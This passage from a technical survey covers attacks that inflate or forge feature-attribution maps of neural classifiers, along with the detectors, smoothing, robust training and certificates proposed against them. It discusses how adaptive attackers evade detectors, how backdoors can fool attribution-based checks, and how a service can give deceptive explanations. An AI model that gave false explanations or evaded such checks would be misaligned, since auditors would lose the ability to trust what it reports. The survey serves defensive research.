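$$s_j = \big\| \nabla_{e_j} \|h_1\|_2 \big\|_2.$$

Zhang, Ma and colleagues prove, assuming that the model is locally linear, that this ranks the tokens in nearly the same order as the gradient for the attacker's whole answer. The next table shows how many attacks still succeeded after masking:

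| First word of the attacker's answer | Output gradient | Hidden-state gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Differs from the normal answer | 0.91% | 0.91% |
| Same as the normal answer | 30.91% | 24.55% |

The hidden-state gradient still misses about a quarter of the attacks in the case it was meant to solve. The percentages are consistent with a test of 110 attacks per case. If that was the test size, the improvement would be only seven attacks, which could be due to chance.

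In broader tests on five kinds of injection, the defence reduced the average success rate from over 90% to less than 2% on all three models. It masks 5% of the tokens in every image, so there are no false alarms. Clean images lose some information too, but this made almost no difference on a general test of the models' abilities.

An attacker might get around this defence by inflating the scores of harmless tokens, which would use up the 5% and leave the important tokens unmasked. Zhang, Ma and colleagues leave adaptive attackers to future work.

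### Asking a person

A person can reject a map that makes no sense, such as one that attributes the label "trailer truck" to a cloud above the truck. But people may accept a false explanation if it looks reasonable.

Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020), in *Deceptive AI Explanations*, tested this with explanations they had manipulated themselves. Participants had to decide whether a model had judged the sentiment of a film review correctly, and the manipulated explanations fooled people. Baniecki and Biecek report 140 participants and 3,500 answers (25 each), although the paper's own abstract gives 200 participants.

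Schneider and colleagues also trained software to recognise the manipulated explanations. With enough knowledge of the subject area, it detected even seemingly minor deceptions with over 80% accuracy. The study shows that false explanations can mislead people, but because it didn't use crafted inputs, it doesn't show how often an attack on the input would produce a convincing false explanation.

People also raise false alarms, because clean gradient maps often look noisy and a model may really rely on something irrelevant, such as the background of a photograph. An auditor who dismissed every implausible map as an attack would miss the model's real faults, which the audit was meant to find.

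### Assumptions and false alarms

| Check | What it assumes about an attack | Clean inputs that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The scores no longer add up (false for correctly computed integrated gradients) | Inputs for which the calculation uses too few steps |
| Recomputing under noise | The inflated scores exist only very close to the crafted input | Inputs near a kink or in a strongly curved region |
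| Comparing methods | The attack affects some methods and not others | Saturated inputs, and others on which methods normally disagree |
| Masking, alarm if the output hardly changes | The inflated features contribute little | Inputs with redundant features or just past a kink |
| Masking, alarm if the class changes | A wrong prediction depends on a few features | Inputs whose correct class depends on a few features |
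| Finding replaced words | The replacements look out of place and affect the prediction | Texts in which an unusual word matters to the prediction |
| Human inspection | The forged map looks implausible | Noisy maps, and correct maps of models that rely on odd features |

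## What cannot be known without a reference

Each check that uses only the input and the model also flags some clean inputs. Better checks might raise fewer false alarms, but there is a general argument that no check can identify crafted inputs without some knowledge of clean ones. It has three premises:

1. The detector has only the input, the model and the attribution map to work with.
2. The input and the model fully determine the map, so the map adds no evidence about how the input came about.
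3. Some natural inputs have the same properties as crafted ones.

If all three are true, the right verdict on an input depends on how common such inputs are in clean data, which we can't know without a reference.

Suppose two clinics use the model from Example B, and each receives the input $(0.975, 1.01)$, for which feature $b$ has a slope of 5. In the first clinic, 2% of clean inputs have $b$ between 1 and 1.02, compared with 1 in 100,000 in the second. If 1 input in 1,000 is crafted at each clinic and all crafted inputs fall in this range, the probability that this input is crafted is 5% in the first clinic and 99% in the second. The input, the model and the map are the same in both clinics, so a detector that uses only these must give both the same answer.

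Bayes' rule shows where the clean data come in:

$$\frac{P(\text{crafted} \mid x)}{P(\text{clean} \mid x)} = \frac{p(x \mid \text{crafted})}{p(x \mid \text{clean})} \cdot \frac{P(\text{crafted})}{P(\text{clean})}.$$

The term $p(x \mid \text{clean})$ describes how often clean data produce an input like $x$, and neither the input nor its map contains this number.

A detector can depend on reference data even if it takes none as input when it runs. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) train a second network to check the first network's predictions. The finished detector needs only the image and the two networks, but it rejects an image if the second network's doubt score for the predicted class reaches the 95th percentile among clean images with the same predicted class. An operator could choose a threshold without any data, but would not know how many clean inputs it flags.

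### What the map and the model reveal

The premise that the map adds no evidence holds for all the attribution methods described so far. This includes SmoothGrad, because its random noise does not depend on the input's origin.

Maps can still help a detector, because they may bring out a pattern that is hard to find in the pixels. In the experiment by Bhusal, Shin and colleagues, the spread of the gradient scores revealed such a pattern for attacked digits. The information was already in the pixels and the model's weights, but the map made it easy to use.

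The model is a more serious problem for the argument, because it contains traces of its training data. For example, many image networks use batch normalisation, which stores the average and variance of internal activations during training. An operator could use these averages, without collecting any clean images, to check whether a suspect image produces unusual activations. The stored averages are themselves a summary of clean data, so this doesn't refute the conclusion, but an operator with a trained model usually has some reference.

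An operator can learn little about a model's normal maps from its predictions. Anders and colleagues trained image classifiers to produce maps in the shape of the number 42. The networks also produced these maps on test images, and their accuracy changed by only about 0.2%. Two networks can therefore agree on almost every prediction and have completely different normal maps. An operator who replaces a network has to recompute all the reference maps, even if the new network makes the same predictions.

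### Do crafted inputs look natural?

A crafted text input can be identical to a natural one. An attacker might write "hit the delete key" to change the attribution map, but an honest person could write the same words, so no one can tell the two cases apart by analyzing the sentence.

An exact match is practically impossible for photographs, so the premise has to be about properties a detector can measure, such as the largest score. The overlap between crafted and clean images in these properties has to be measured. If it is very small, detection can work well.

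Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, found that adversarial examples follow a different distribution from the original data. Their statistical test reliably flagged sets of 10 to 100 images that contained adversarial examples, but it needs clean images for comparison. The attacks they studied targeted the predicted class rather than importance scores.

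A difference between sets of inputs may be too small to identify single crafted inputs. Suppose crafted inputs score half a standard deviation higher than clean ones on some bell-shaped statistic. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a test on one input catches 3% of crafted inputs, while a test on the average of 100 crafted inputs detects them more than 99% of the time. But if only 10 of those 100 inputs are crafted, the detection rate drops to 3%. Such a test is therefore unlikely to catch an attacker who sends one crafted image among many clean ones.

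Grosse and colleagues therefore also trained a classifier with an extra output for adversarial images. It either detected more than 80% of them or forced the attacker to make the perturbation over 150% larger. This method can classify single images, but it requires both clean and attacked training data.

Crafted inputs might also lie in places where the model is unusually curved. Sarpong and Commey attribute the published attacks to the piecewise-linear geometry of ReLU networks, and an operator can look for nearby kinks using only the input and the model. However, the operator again needs clean inputs for comparison to judge whether the curvature is unusual. Like recomputing the map under noise, this check would flag the original input in Example B as well as the crafted one. It would find nothing in the linear example $a + 20b - 20c$, where an attacker can inflate integrated gradients without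 any curvature.

A stronger objection is that crafted inputs may lie off the data manifold, the surface on which real data lie. In the bank example by Anders and colleagues, taxes are always exactly 0.4 times income. If an applicant's numbers violate this rule, that input alone is enough to be certain that it isn't a genuine data point. The reference here is the tax law instead of a dataset.

Nobody has such a formula for photographs, so one has to estimate the surface from clean data. Anders and colleagues either fit a flat surface through an image's nearest neighbours in the training set or train an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct the data. Training the autoencoder on the small images of CIFAR-10 took about 48 hours on four graphics processors.

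They repair maps by removing the part of the gradient at right angles to the estimated surface. For the bank's manipulated model, this raises gender's share of the gradient from 0.06% to 88%, close to the 90% in the original model. The repair is meant for tampered models, but an operator could use the same estimate to measure how far a suspect input is from the surface. This measurement would miss attacks that stay on the surface, as natural-sounding sentences presumably do.

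### Knowing where the input came from

An operator may know more than the input, the model and the map. For example, if a hospital's scanner adds a cryptographic signature to each file, any later change to the file invalidates the signature. The hospital can then detect the change without a clean population or a threshold. The signature replaces the original as the reference, but it can't reveal changes made before the scan.

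*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) recommends using kinds of input for which attacks are inherently harder to craft. For instance, a service could ask for two photographs from different angles, so that an attacker would have to craft both. To judge the difference between the two importance maps, the operator would still need to know how much such maps differ for honest users.

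A service can also record earlier requests. Stateful detectors search these records for series of similar inputs, which gradient-free attacks such as TextExplanationFooler often send. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that an adaptive attack got past the paper's detector only by adding a substantial amount of noise. It argues that any other way around the detector would need similarly large changes, but a result for one attack doesn't prove this.

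The detector was built for attacks on predictions, but the same idea should work for attacks on maps, if those attacks need many queries. It does not protect against an attacker who has the weights, because this attacker can search offline and submit only the finished input. The operator also needs to know how often honest users send near-duplicates, such as several photographs of the same scene.

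### Detecting attacks is nearly as hard as resisting them

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that a good detector can be turned into a good classifier. Suppose a detector accepts an original image $x$ and labels it correctly. Suppose also that for every image within a distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$, it either gives the correct label or rejects the image. One can then build a classifier that withstands all attacks up to $\varepsilon/2$, without a reject option:

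1. Run the detector on the suspect image. If the detector accepts it, use the label.
2. Otherwise, search for any image within $\varepsilon/2$ of the suspect image that the detector accepts, and use that image's label.

The search always succeeds because the original image is within range and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most $\varepsilon/2 + \varepsilon/2 = \varepsilon$ from the original, and within this distance the detector accepts only images that it labels correctly. The idea comes from error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust up to $\varepsilon/2$ yields a detector robust up to $\varepsilon$.

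The theorem can be used to check whether a published detection rate is plausible. One detector for CIFAR-10 had a claimed accuracy of 75% under attack, for perturbations of Euclidean length 2.9. If this were correct, a classifier with 75% accuracy would exist at length 1.45, where the best known result at the time was 30%. Tramèr examined 14 detectors, and the results claimed for 12 of them implied a classifier better than any then known. One of the two exceptions was the masking detector of Jha and colleagues, whose published results implied a classifier with an accuracy of at least 30%, compared with 55% for the best one known.

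The theorem doesn't cover label-preserving inflation, because it counts an attack as successful only if the detector accepts an image with a wrong label. A detector that accepts every inflated map could still be perfect by this definition.

The proof seems to carry over to maps, although this is an inference and not one of Tramèr's results. Suppose a detector accepts all clean inputs, and accepts a changed input within $\varepsilon$ of the original only if the two maps differ by at most $\tau$. Given a suspect input within $\varepsilon/2$ of the original, one could search within $\varepsilon/2$ of the suspect input for an input that the detector accepts, and use its map. The accepted input is within $\varepsilon$ of the original, so its map differs from the original's by at most $\tau$. A robust detector for inflated scores would therefore yield a slow but robust attribution method.

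In Example B, the inputs $(1, 0.99)$ and $(1, 1.01)$ could both be clean. They are 0.02 apart, but their slopes for $b$ are 0 and 5. A detector that accepts both can't be robust at $\varepsilon = 0.02$, however much computing power it has, because an attacker could turn one into the other. This problem rarely arises for labels, since clean images of different classes are usually far apart. It may be common for maps, because random noise alone can reorder the scores, and two noisy photographs of the same scene could have quite different maps.

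### The bouncer problem

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, study explanations from a remote service that may lie. Their analogy is a bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but gives another reason, such as white shoes. Similarly, a bank could reject an applicant because of age, then make up a second classifier that ignores age but also rejects the applicant, and explain that one instead. Such a classifier is easy to find because, for a yes-or-no decision, half of all possible classifiers that use only permitted features give the required answer.

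A user provably can't tell from a single explanation that the reason given for a decision is false. But if a service refuses one person because of a permitted feature, according to its explanation, and then accepts someone else with the same feature, that reason can't be true. Whenever a service uses a forbidden feature, at least one pair of inputs has the same permitted features but gets different decisions. A user who tried every possible input would be certain to find such a pair.

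To estimate how many attempts this takes, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 networks on the German Credit dataset, records of 1,000 bank customers. Replacing four sensitive features with another customer's values changed the decision in 4.25% of cases. Replacing only sex and marital status changed it in 0.27%. They estimate that a user would have to test 160 pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second to be 99% confident of catching the service. If the tests were independent, about 106 and 1,700 would be enough.

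In this problem, the service provides a false explanation. An operator who runs the model and computes the map on trusted software doesn't face that risk, so the proof doesn't apply to crafted inputs.

Queries can settle whether a service uses a forbidden feature because they reveal how its model behaves. More queries don't help against crafted inputs, since a model's behavior can't settle who produced an input. In Example B, we already know the whole formula, so queries would add nothing, and we still don't know where $(0.975, 1.01)$ came from.

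### Impossibility theorems for feature attribution

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines what someone can learn about a model from its attribution scores. Its main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

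Suppose a user wants to know how the output responds when a feature changes a little, and looks only at the scores. The theorem states that any rule for deciding between two possible answers satisfies

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

where both are worst-case rates over all models in the class. Sensitivity is the rate at which the rule correctly chooses one answer, and specificity the rate at which it correctly chooses the other. A coin flip reaches ½ for both, and the theorem rules out doing better.

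You cannot tell from an integrated gradients score alone whether raising a feature slightly would increase or decrease the output. Suppose two models each have a single feature $x$. The first outputs $\max(0, x - 1)$. The second outputs $2x$ up to $x = 1$ and $3 - x$ after that. At $x = 2$, both models output 1, and both scores are also 1 if the baseline input is 0. But raising $x$ slightly increases the first output and decreases the second.

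The theorem requires that the class of models be rich enough to include such piecewise linear functions, as is usually true of neural networks, and that the baseline input lie outside the neighbourhood. It does not apply to plain gradients, because Bilodeau and colleagues prove that one can always tell from the gradient whether the output is sensitive to a feature if the neighbourhood is small enough.

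They also tested networks trained on real data. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing at finding which direction to change a feature and at identifying features the output is sensitive to. On images, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did no better. The neighbourhoods in these tests extended 10% of a feature's range in each direction, which is wider than the gradient's guarantee covers.

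These results concern the model's behaviour, not the origin of the input, and they assume a user who has only the scores. An operator can also run the model. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this because the operator can then answer questions about the model's behaviour directly, by querying it many times on inputs close to the original.

An auditor who receives integrated gradients scores without the model probably can't tell whether a score is inflated relative to the model's local behaviour. For any score, there are models in which the feature matters locally and models in which it doesn't.

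*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated. This is a different problem from crafted inputs, because it arises when equally good models rank the same features differently, which can happen without any attacker.

### Attackers who know the detector

Detectors with excellent published results have repeatedly failed against adaptive attackers. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors and concluded that the properties thought to distinguish adversarial examples are not intrinsic to them. Tramèr found that most of the 14 detectors in the later survey had not originally been tested against adaptive attacks, and notes that other researchers have since broken many of them. *GraphRectify* (2026) still describes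 such failures as common.

Another weakness of detectors that rely on attribution maps is that the attacker may also control the map. Noppel showed that backdoors that also manipulated the map could evade SentiNet, which uses Grad-CAM to locate backdoor triggers.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained their detector against adaptive attacks from the start, and it did much better than the alternatives they tested. But on CIFAR-10, with about 5% false alarms, it missed 57% of successful adversarial images when the attack limited the change to each pixel. It missed 96% under an attack that limited the Euclidean length of the whole change, which wasn't used in training. On STL-10, the figures were 51% and 38%, so the second kind of attack isn't always more effective.

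All of these attackers wanted to cause a wrong prediction or hide a backdoor. There is reason to expect similar trouble with inflated scores, because the term $p(x \mid \text{crafted})$ in Bayes' rule depends on what the attacker chooses to do. A detector that fits known attacks may therefore not fit new ones.

### Impossible, expensive or untested

Some crafted inputs cannot be detected from their content. Examples are a sentence that an honest person could just as well have written, and an input like the one in Example B if clean inputs like it are as common as crafted ones. More computing power doesn't help, and more clean data can only show how likely an attack is. This doesn't mean that attacks on photographs usually produce such inputs.

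In other cases detection is possible in principle but would require checking too many inputs. A user could expose the lying service by trying every input, and Tramèr's classifier works if one can search all images near the suspect one. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about $10^{71{,}820}$ neighbours that differ from it by at most one brightness level in each value. Shortcuts may exist, as they did for the German Credit data, where a few hundred or a few thousand tests were enough.

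Tramèr doubts that more computing power would make predictions robust. Adversarial training already reaches 100% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images from the training set but fails on new ones, which suggests that more data is needed. Tramèr's construction needs no extra training data, so a detector that worked would also be a breakthrough in classification. This does not rule out robust detection. People easily recognise slightly altered images, so robust classification must be possible in some form.

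It is unclear how well label-preserving inflation can be detected, mainly because hardly anyone has studied it. Noppel lists as an open research question how well current detectors perform on attacks that change only the explanation. He expects them to do about as well as they do on other attacks, unless they rely on explanations themselves. He also points out that forging an explanation takes at least as large a perturbation as forging a prediction, which should help methods that look for traces of the perturbation in the input.

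## Bounding the change instead of detecting it

If no small perturbation can change an importance score by more than a known amount, an operator doesn't need to find out whether an input is crafted, because the original input's score must be within that amount of the score the operator sees. Such a limit can come from how the operator computes the importance map, how the developer trains the network, or a certificate, which is a proof about one input. The limit covers only perturbations below a stated size.

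### Smoothing the map

Averaging over noise, as SmoothGrad does, limits how fast the map can change. In Example B, the slope for $b$ jumps from 0 to 5 at $b = 1$. If the operator adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to $b$, the average slope is

$$5\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{b - 1}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. With $\sigma = 0.1$, this is $5\,\Phi(-0.1) = 2.30$ at the original input and $5\,\Phi(0.1) = 2.70$ at the crafted one. The slope for $a$ is always 2, so $b$'s share rises from $2.30/4.30$, or 53%, to $2.70/4.70$, or 57%.

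| Noise on $b$ | Share of $b$, original input | Share of $b$, crafted input |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 71% |
| $\sigma = 0.01$ | 28% | 68% |
| $\sigma = 0.1$ | 53% | 57% |
| $\sigma = 0.5$ | 55% | 56% |

In general, moving $b$ by $h$ changes the average slope by at most $5h / (\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$, which is 0.4 here. More noise therefore reduces the maximum change an attacker can cause. But smoothing also changes the clean score, from 0% to 53%, so it makes the two maps similar without restoring the original one.

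The calculation assumes an exact average. With 50 noisy copies, the estimated slope for $b$ has a standard error of 0.35, almost as large as the effect of the attack.

The result of smoothing also depends on whether one averages the slopes or their absolute values. For the earlier ripple $0.001 \sin(5000\,b)$, under noise of 0.1, the signed slopes average to almost zero, but their absolute values average to 3.2. A map smoothed with absolute values therefore still shows the ripple as important when it is not.

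Noise protects less well when there are many features. In the one-unit model, shifting every number in a 224 by 224 colour image by 0.01 could move the unit's input $u$ by 3.9, but adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 to every number moves it by only about 0.15. To average over a range of 3.9, the operator would need noise far larger than the range of pixel values. This is a worst case, and smoothing has done better in experiments.

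Dombrowski and colleagues lower their curvature bound by replacing each ReLU with a softplus of low sharpness $\beta$ when they compute the map, while the ReLU network still makes the predictions. They prove that, for a network with a single ReLU, this replacement is the same as averaging over noise with a certain bell-shaped distribution. In Example B, $\beta = 17$ corresponds to noise of about 0.1, and the resulting shares for $b$ are 53% and 58%.

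They found that a $\beta$ of around 1 works well in practice. Lowering $\beta$ brought manipulated maps back towards the originals for all the attribution methods they tried. When they attacked the smoothed maps directly, as an adaptive attacker would, the crafted maps resembled the target less than without smoothing. SmoothGrad was about as robust, but it needs one pass through the network for each noisy copy, typically 10 to 50, whereas the softplus map needs only one.

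Tang and colleagues object that Ghorbani and Abid had already replaced ReLU with softplus and could still easily manipulate the maps. But Ghorbani and Abid used softplus only to guide the search, and their attack succeeded on the ReLU network. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* points out that it's unclear how much the replacement helps vision transformers, because they already use smooth activation functions.

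*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* reports much larger gains for a recent variant of integrated gradients. Under perturbations chosen by an attacker, the variant's maps on ImageNet were on average about 90 times as stable as those of the next-best method. On two of the three measures, they changed less under attack than the other methods' maps did under random noise. These results were measured against one attack and do not bound how much the maps can change. Stability alone is also weak evidence of quality, since a map that ignored the input would be perfectly stable.

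### Training the network

A developer can instead train the network so that its gradient changes less around each training image. Penalising curvature or changes in the importance map does this directly, but requires second derivatives. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* reports that training with an explicit curvature penalty takes about four times as much computation as ordinary training. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the penalty gave the highest accuracy of the robust methods compared. A larger learning rate gave competitive accuracy with almost no extra computation.

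Singh, Kumari and colleagues (2019), in *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment*, train the gradient to resemble the image. With $g(x)$ for the gradient of the correct class's score, the triangle inequality gives

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \|g(x + \delta) - g(x)\| \;\le\; 2 \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \|g(x + \delta) - (x + \delta)\| + \varepsilon.$$

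If the gradient is always close to the image, then an image and a slightly perturbed copy of it must have similar gradients. At each training step, Attributional Robustness Training (ART) searches for the perturbed image that aligns worst with its own gradient, and trains on that image. The loss pulls the correct class's gradient towards the image and pushes the gradient of the highest-scoring wrong class away from it.

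They tested the networks by attacking integrated gradients in the style of Ghorbani and Abid. The table shows the top-$k$ overlap between the maps before and after the attack, with accuracy on clean images in brackets.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Penalty on changes in the map | Adversarial training | ART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40% (95.3%) | – | 69% (87.3%) | 93% (89.8%) |
| House numbers | 60% (95.7%) | – | 40% (92.8%) | 61% (95.5%) |
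| Traffic signs | 69% (99.4%) | 75% (97.0%) | 86% (98.4%) | 92% (98.5%) |
| Flowers | 38% (93.9%) | 65% (85.3%) | 81% (92.6%) | 80% (93.2%) |

On CIFAR-10, ART more than doubled the overlap but lowered accuracy by 5.5 percentage points. On the house-number dataset, it barely changed the overlap, although the rank correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.73. The older penalty on map changes lowered accuracy on the flower dataset by almost 9 points and helped less than adversarial training.

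The inequality does not guarantee these results, because it applies to gradient saliency rather than integrated gradients. It also requires the gradient and the image to be close in distance, while ART's loss only aligns their directions. The gradient may also come to look like the image whatever the network relies on, though the pressure on the wrong class's gradient presumably works against this.

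Tang and colleagues avoid second derivatives by constraining only the network's outputs. Their method, ATEX, fine-tunes a network in three steps:

1. Move a training image a short way along its SmoothGrad gradient, and record the original network's output there.
2. From that point, move at right angles to the gradient.
3. Train the new network to give the recorded output at the final point.

If the output changes only along one direction, the gradient has to keep pointing in that direction. The gradient's length can still change, so ATEX does not prevent inflation of the raw scores.

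ATEX was tested against an attack designed to inflate the scores in a randomly placed square of 5 by 5 pixels. On small greyscale images of clothing, with changes of up to 0.08, the rank correlation between the maps before and after the attack was 0.71 with ATEX and 0.54 for a network that only used softplus units. The top-$k$ overlap was 67% with ATEX and 50% for the softplus network. Accuracy was 86.7% with protection at this strength, compared with 88.7% with protection against changes of up to 0.02. On handwritten digits, accuracy stayed at about 99%, but the gains were smaller, and against the weakest attack the top-$k$ overlap was lower than without ATEX. The results don't include the square's share of the scores, which the attack was meant to increase.

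### Certifying pixels

Robust training may fail against a stronger attack than the one used to test it. A certificate holds against every attack within its limits, including those nobody has invented yet. The first certificates for attribution maps gave one number per image, such as a minimum overlap between the top pixels before and after an attack. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify each pixel separately:

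1. Compute the maps of 100 copies of the image, each with random noise of standard deviation $\sigma = 0.15$.
2. In each map, mark the top $K$% of pixels as important and the rest as unimportant.
3. For each pixel, test whether it gets the same mark with a probability above $\tau = 0.75$. If so, certify the pixel as important or unimportant. Otherwise, abstain.

The certificate covers every perturbation with a Euclidean length below

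$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau) = 0.15 \cdot 0.674 = 0.10.$$

If a mark has probability $p$, it still has probability at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma)$ after the image moves by a distance $r$. If $p$ is above 0.75, the probability after the move stays above ½ for every $r$ below $R$, so most noisy copies still give the same mark.

In Example B, with noise of 0.1 on $b$, the radius is 0.067. The method certifies $b$ as unimportant if it is below 0.933 and as important if it is above 1.067. The original input (0.99) and the crafted one (1.01) are between these thresholds, so the method abstains on both.

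Distance is symmetric, so the operator can compute the certificate on a suspect image. If the image is within $R$ of its original, a pixel certified as important in one is also important in most noisy copies of the other. The operator doesn't need the original or any reference data, and doesn't have to decide whether there was an attack. Within $R$, the method can't certify the opposite mark, but it may abstain, for example if the probability drops from 0.76 to 0.55. Anani and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the guarantee when they say that a certified pixel is certified with the same mark everywhere within $R$.

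The proof works for any attribution method, even if the predicted class changes. It assumes a limit on the Euclidean length of the input change and allows a small chance of error, 0.1% in the experiments, because the method estimates probabilities from samples. The method certifies only whether a pixel is in the top $K$%, so it doesn't detect inflated scores that leave the ranking unchanged.

The certified radii are very small. Anani and colleagues tested 0.10, 0.17 and 0.22 on ImageNet images of 224 by 224 pixels. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing 650 of an image's 150,528 values by one brightness level each uses up a radius of 0.10. Ghorbani and Abid's limit of 8 levels per pixel allows a change of length about 12, over 50 times the largest certified radius, so the certificates don't cover the attacks that motivated them.

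Even at a radius of 0.10, the method certified almost no pixels for gradient saliency, gradient times input and integrated gradients when they scored the input pixels. Layer-wise relevance propagation did much better, and RISE, which masks random parts of the image and does not use gradients, did best. A developer who wants certified maps may have to give up the gradient methods that attackers exploit most easily.

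A pixel can be certified as important without being informative. Anani and colleagues assembled grids of four images from different classes and checked whether the pixels certified as important were in the correct quarter. Gradient saliency, applied to the network's last spatial layer instead of the pixels, had one of the highest certification rates but located the correct quarter no better than chance. Its maps were grid-like patterns that hardly changed from image to image.

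The method computes 100 maps per image, so it was tested on only 100 images. With RISE, which uses 6,000 masks per map, a certificate takes about 600,000 runs of the network. Larger radii need either more noise, which makes the maps less stable, or a higher $\tau$, which needs more samples. With $\tau$ raised to 0.95, the method certified nothing, because even if all 100 copies agree, one can only conclude with 99.9% confidence that the probability of agreement is above 93%.

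### Certifying that a map finds the altered features

*EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) offers a different guarantee, for cases where an attacker alters a few features to change the prediction and wants those features to keep low scores. It guarantees that at least a certain number of the altered features will appear among the highest-scoring ones.

The method requires a special kind of classifier. For an input with $d$ features, it draws many random subsets of $k$ features, masks everything else, and classifies each subset with an ordinary model. The class with the most votes is the prediction. The score of feature $i$ for the predicted class $\hat{y}$ is

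$$\alpha_i = \frac{1}{d}\, P\big(\text{a subset votes for } \hat{y} \;\big|\; \text{it contains feature } i\big).$$

The scores add up to the fraction of subsets that vote for $\hat{y}$, much like completeness.

Suppose a text has ten words and each subset is a single word ($k = 1$). Seven words vote for "positive" and three for "negative". An attacker has to flip at least three votes to make "negative" win, and can flip a word's vote only by altering that word. If the attacker alters exactly three words, six words now vote for "negative" and have a score of 0.1 for that class, while the other four score 0. A list of the six highest-scoring words must contain all three altered words, and a list of five must contain at least two.

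With larger subsets, an altered feature can also raise the scores of unaltered features in the same subsets. Wang and Jia bound this effect by noting that an unaltered feature can gain only from subsets that also contain an altered one. If the original class's share of the votes exceeded the new class's by $\Delta$, the altered features' scores for the new class must rise by at least $\Delta / 2k$ in total. If this minimum rise is large enough, some altered features must overtake unaltered ones. The certified detection size $\mathcal{D}(x, T)$ is the number of altered features that the proof guarantees will be among the top $e$, for any attack that alters at most $T$ features and changes the prediction.

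For images, they treated each 14-by-14-pixel patch as a feature, masked 95% of the patches at a time and reported the top 5%. The table gives the certified size as a fraction of $T$, averaged over test images.

| Dataset | $T = 1$ | $T = 3$ | $T = 5$ | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
| ImageNette | 96% | 89% | 84% | 94% |
| ImageNet-100 | 86% | 74% | 63% | 70% |

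On ImageNette, the list is guaranteed to contain, on average, 4.2 of the 5 altered patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 256 such patches, so the list is about 13 patches long and also contains at least eight unaltered ones. The attacker can change each patch by any amount, whereas the pixel certificates limit the size of the change.

Most of the computation is in the classifier, which runs the underlying model 10,000 times per image. The scores and certificates reuse these runs and add less than half a second. Accuracy can also fall when the model sees only 5% of the patches. The ensemble reaches 72% on CIFAR-10, compared with 95% for Singh and colleagues' ordinarily trained network, though the two networks are different.

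An operator who has only a crafted input can't compute its certificate, because $\mathcal{D}(x, T)$ depends on the votes and scores of the clean original. The operator can instead measure certified sizes on clean test data before deployment.

The pixel certificate guarantees that the important pixels stay the same under an attack, whether or not they include the pixels the attacker altered. Wang and Jia's EnsembleSHAP certificate instead relies on the map changing so that the altered features rise to the top. Its proof also assumes that the attack changes the prediction, because that change forces the scores up by at least $\Delta / 2k$. If the attack preserves the label, there is no minimum increase and the certificate guarantees nothing. It therefore doesn't cover the inflated scores that are the main problem here, and the pixel certificate covers them only for very small perturbations.

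### Which model does a smoothed score explain?

A limit on how much a map can change may also suppress changes that should happen. If a perturbation changes the output, a faithful map should often change too, and under completeness the sum of its scores must change. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) criticise the usual robustness measures because they largely ignore differences in the output, and so count weaknesses of the network as faults of the attribution method.

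Another objection to smoothing is that it explains a different model from the one deployed. At the original input in Example B, the deployed model has a slope of 0 for $b$, but the smoothed map gives 2.3, which is the correct score for the smoothed model. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, call the smoothed model a surrogate and define the "explanation gap" as the squared difference between the two models' gradients, summed over the data.

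The surrogate is usually only implicit, so they measure something related, which is how far a method shifts the average spatial frequency of the plain gradient map. A high frequency means a lot of fine, grainy detail. As a percentage of the plain map's value, the shifts were:

| Method | Small ReLU network | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 27% | 6% | 0.5% |
| Grad-CAM | 25% | 49% | 18% |
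| Integrated gradients | 2% | 4% | 0.5% |

SmoothGrad's gap varies a lot between networks and is negligible for the transformer. However, a small shift doesn't prove that a map is faithful, because two equally grainy maps can highlight different parts of the image.

One reply is that a local average of the slope means more than the slope at a single point. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) repeats this argument from the case for SmoothGrad. Example B supports it for changes of a realistic size. Raising $b$ from 0.99 to 1.09 increases the output by 0.45, while lowering it to 0.89 leaves the output unchanged. The true slope of 0 predicts no change in either case. The smoothed slope predicts a rise of 0.23 and a fall of 0.23, which halves the mean squared error. For changes of less than 0.01, however, the output stays the same, exactly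 as the true slope predicts, so the smoothed slope is wrong.

*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) tested this on handwritten digits. Infidelity measures how poorly the scores predict the output's response to perturbations. As the smoothing radius grew from 0.1 to 2.0, the maps became steadily more stable, while infidelity first fell and then gradually rose. Moderate smoothing therefore improved both stability and faithfulness, but further smoothing made the maps less faithful. Adversarial training improved both stability and faithfulness for every attribution method tested.

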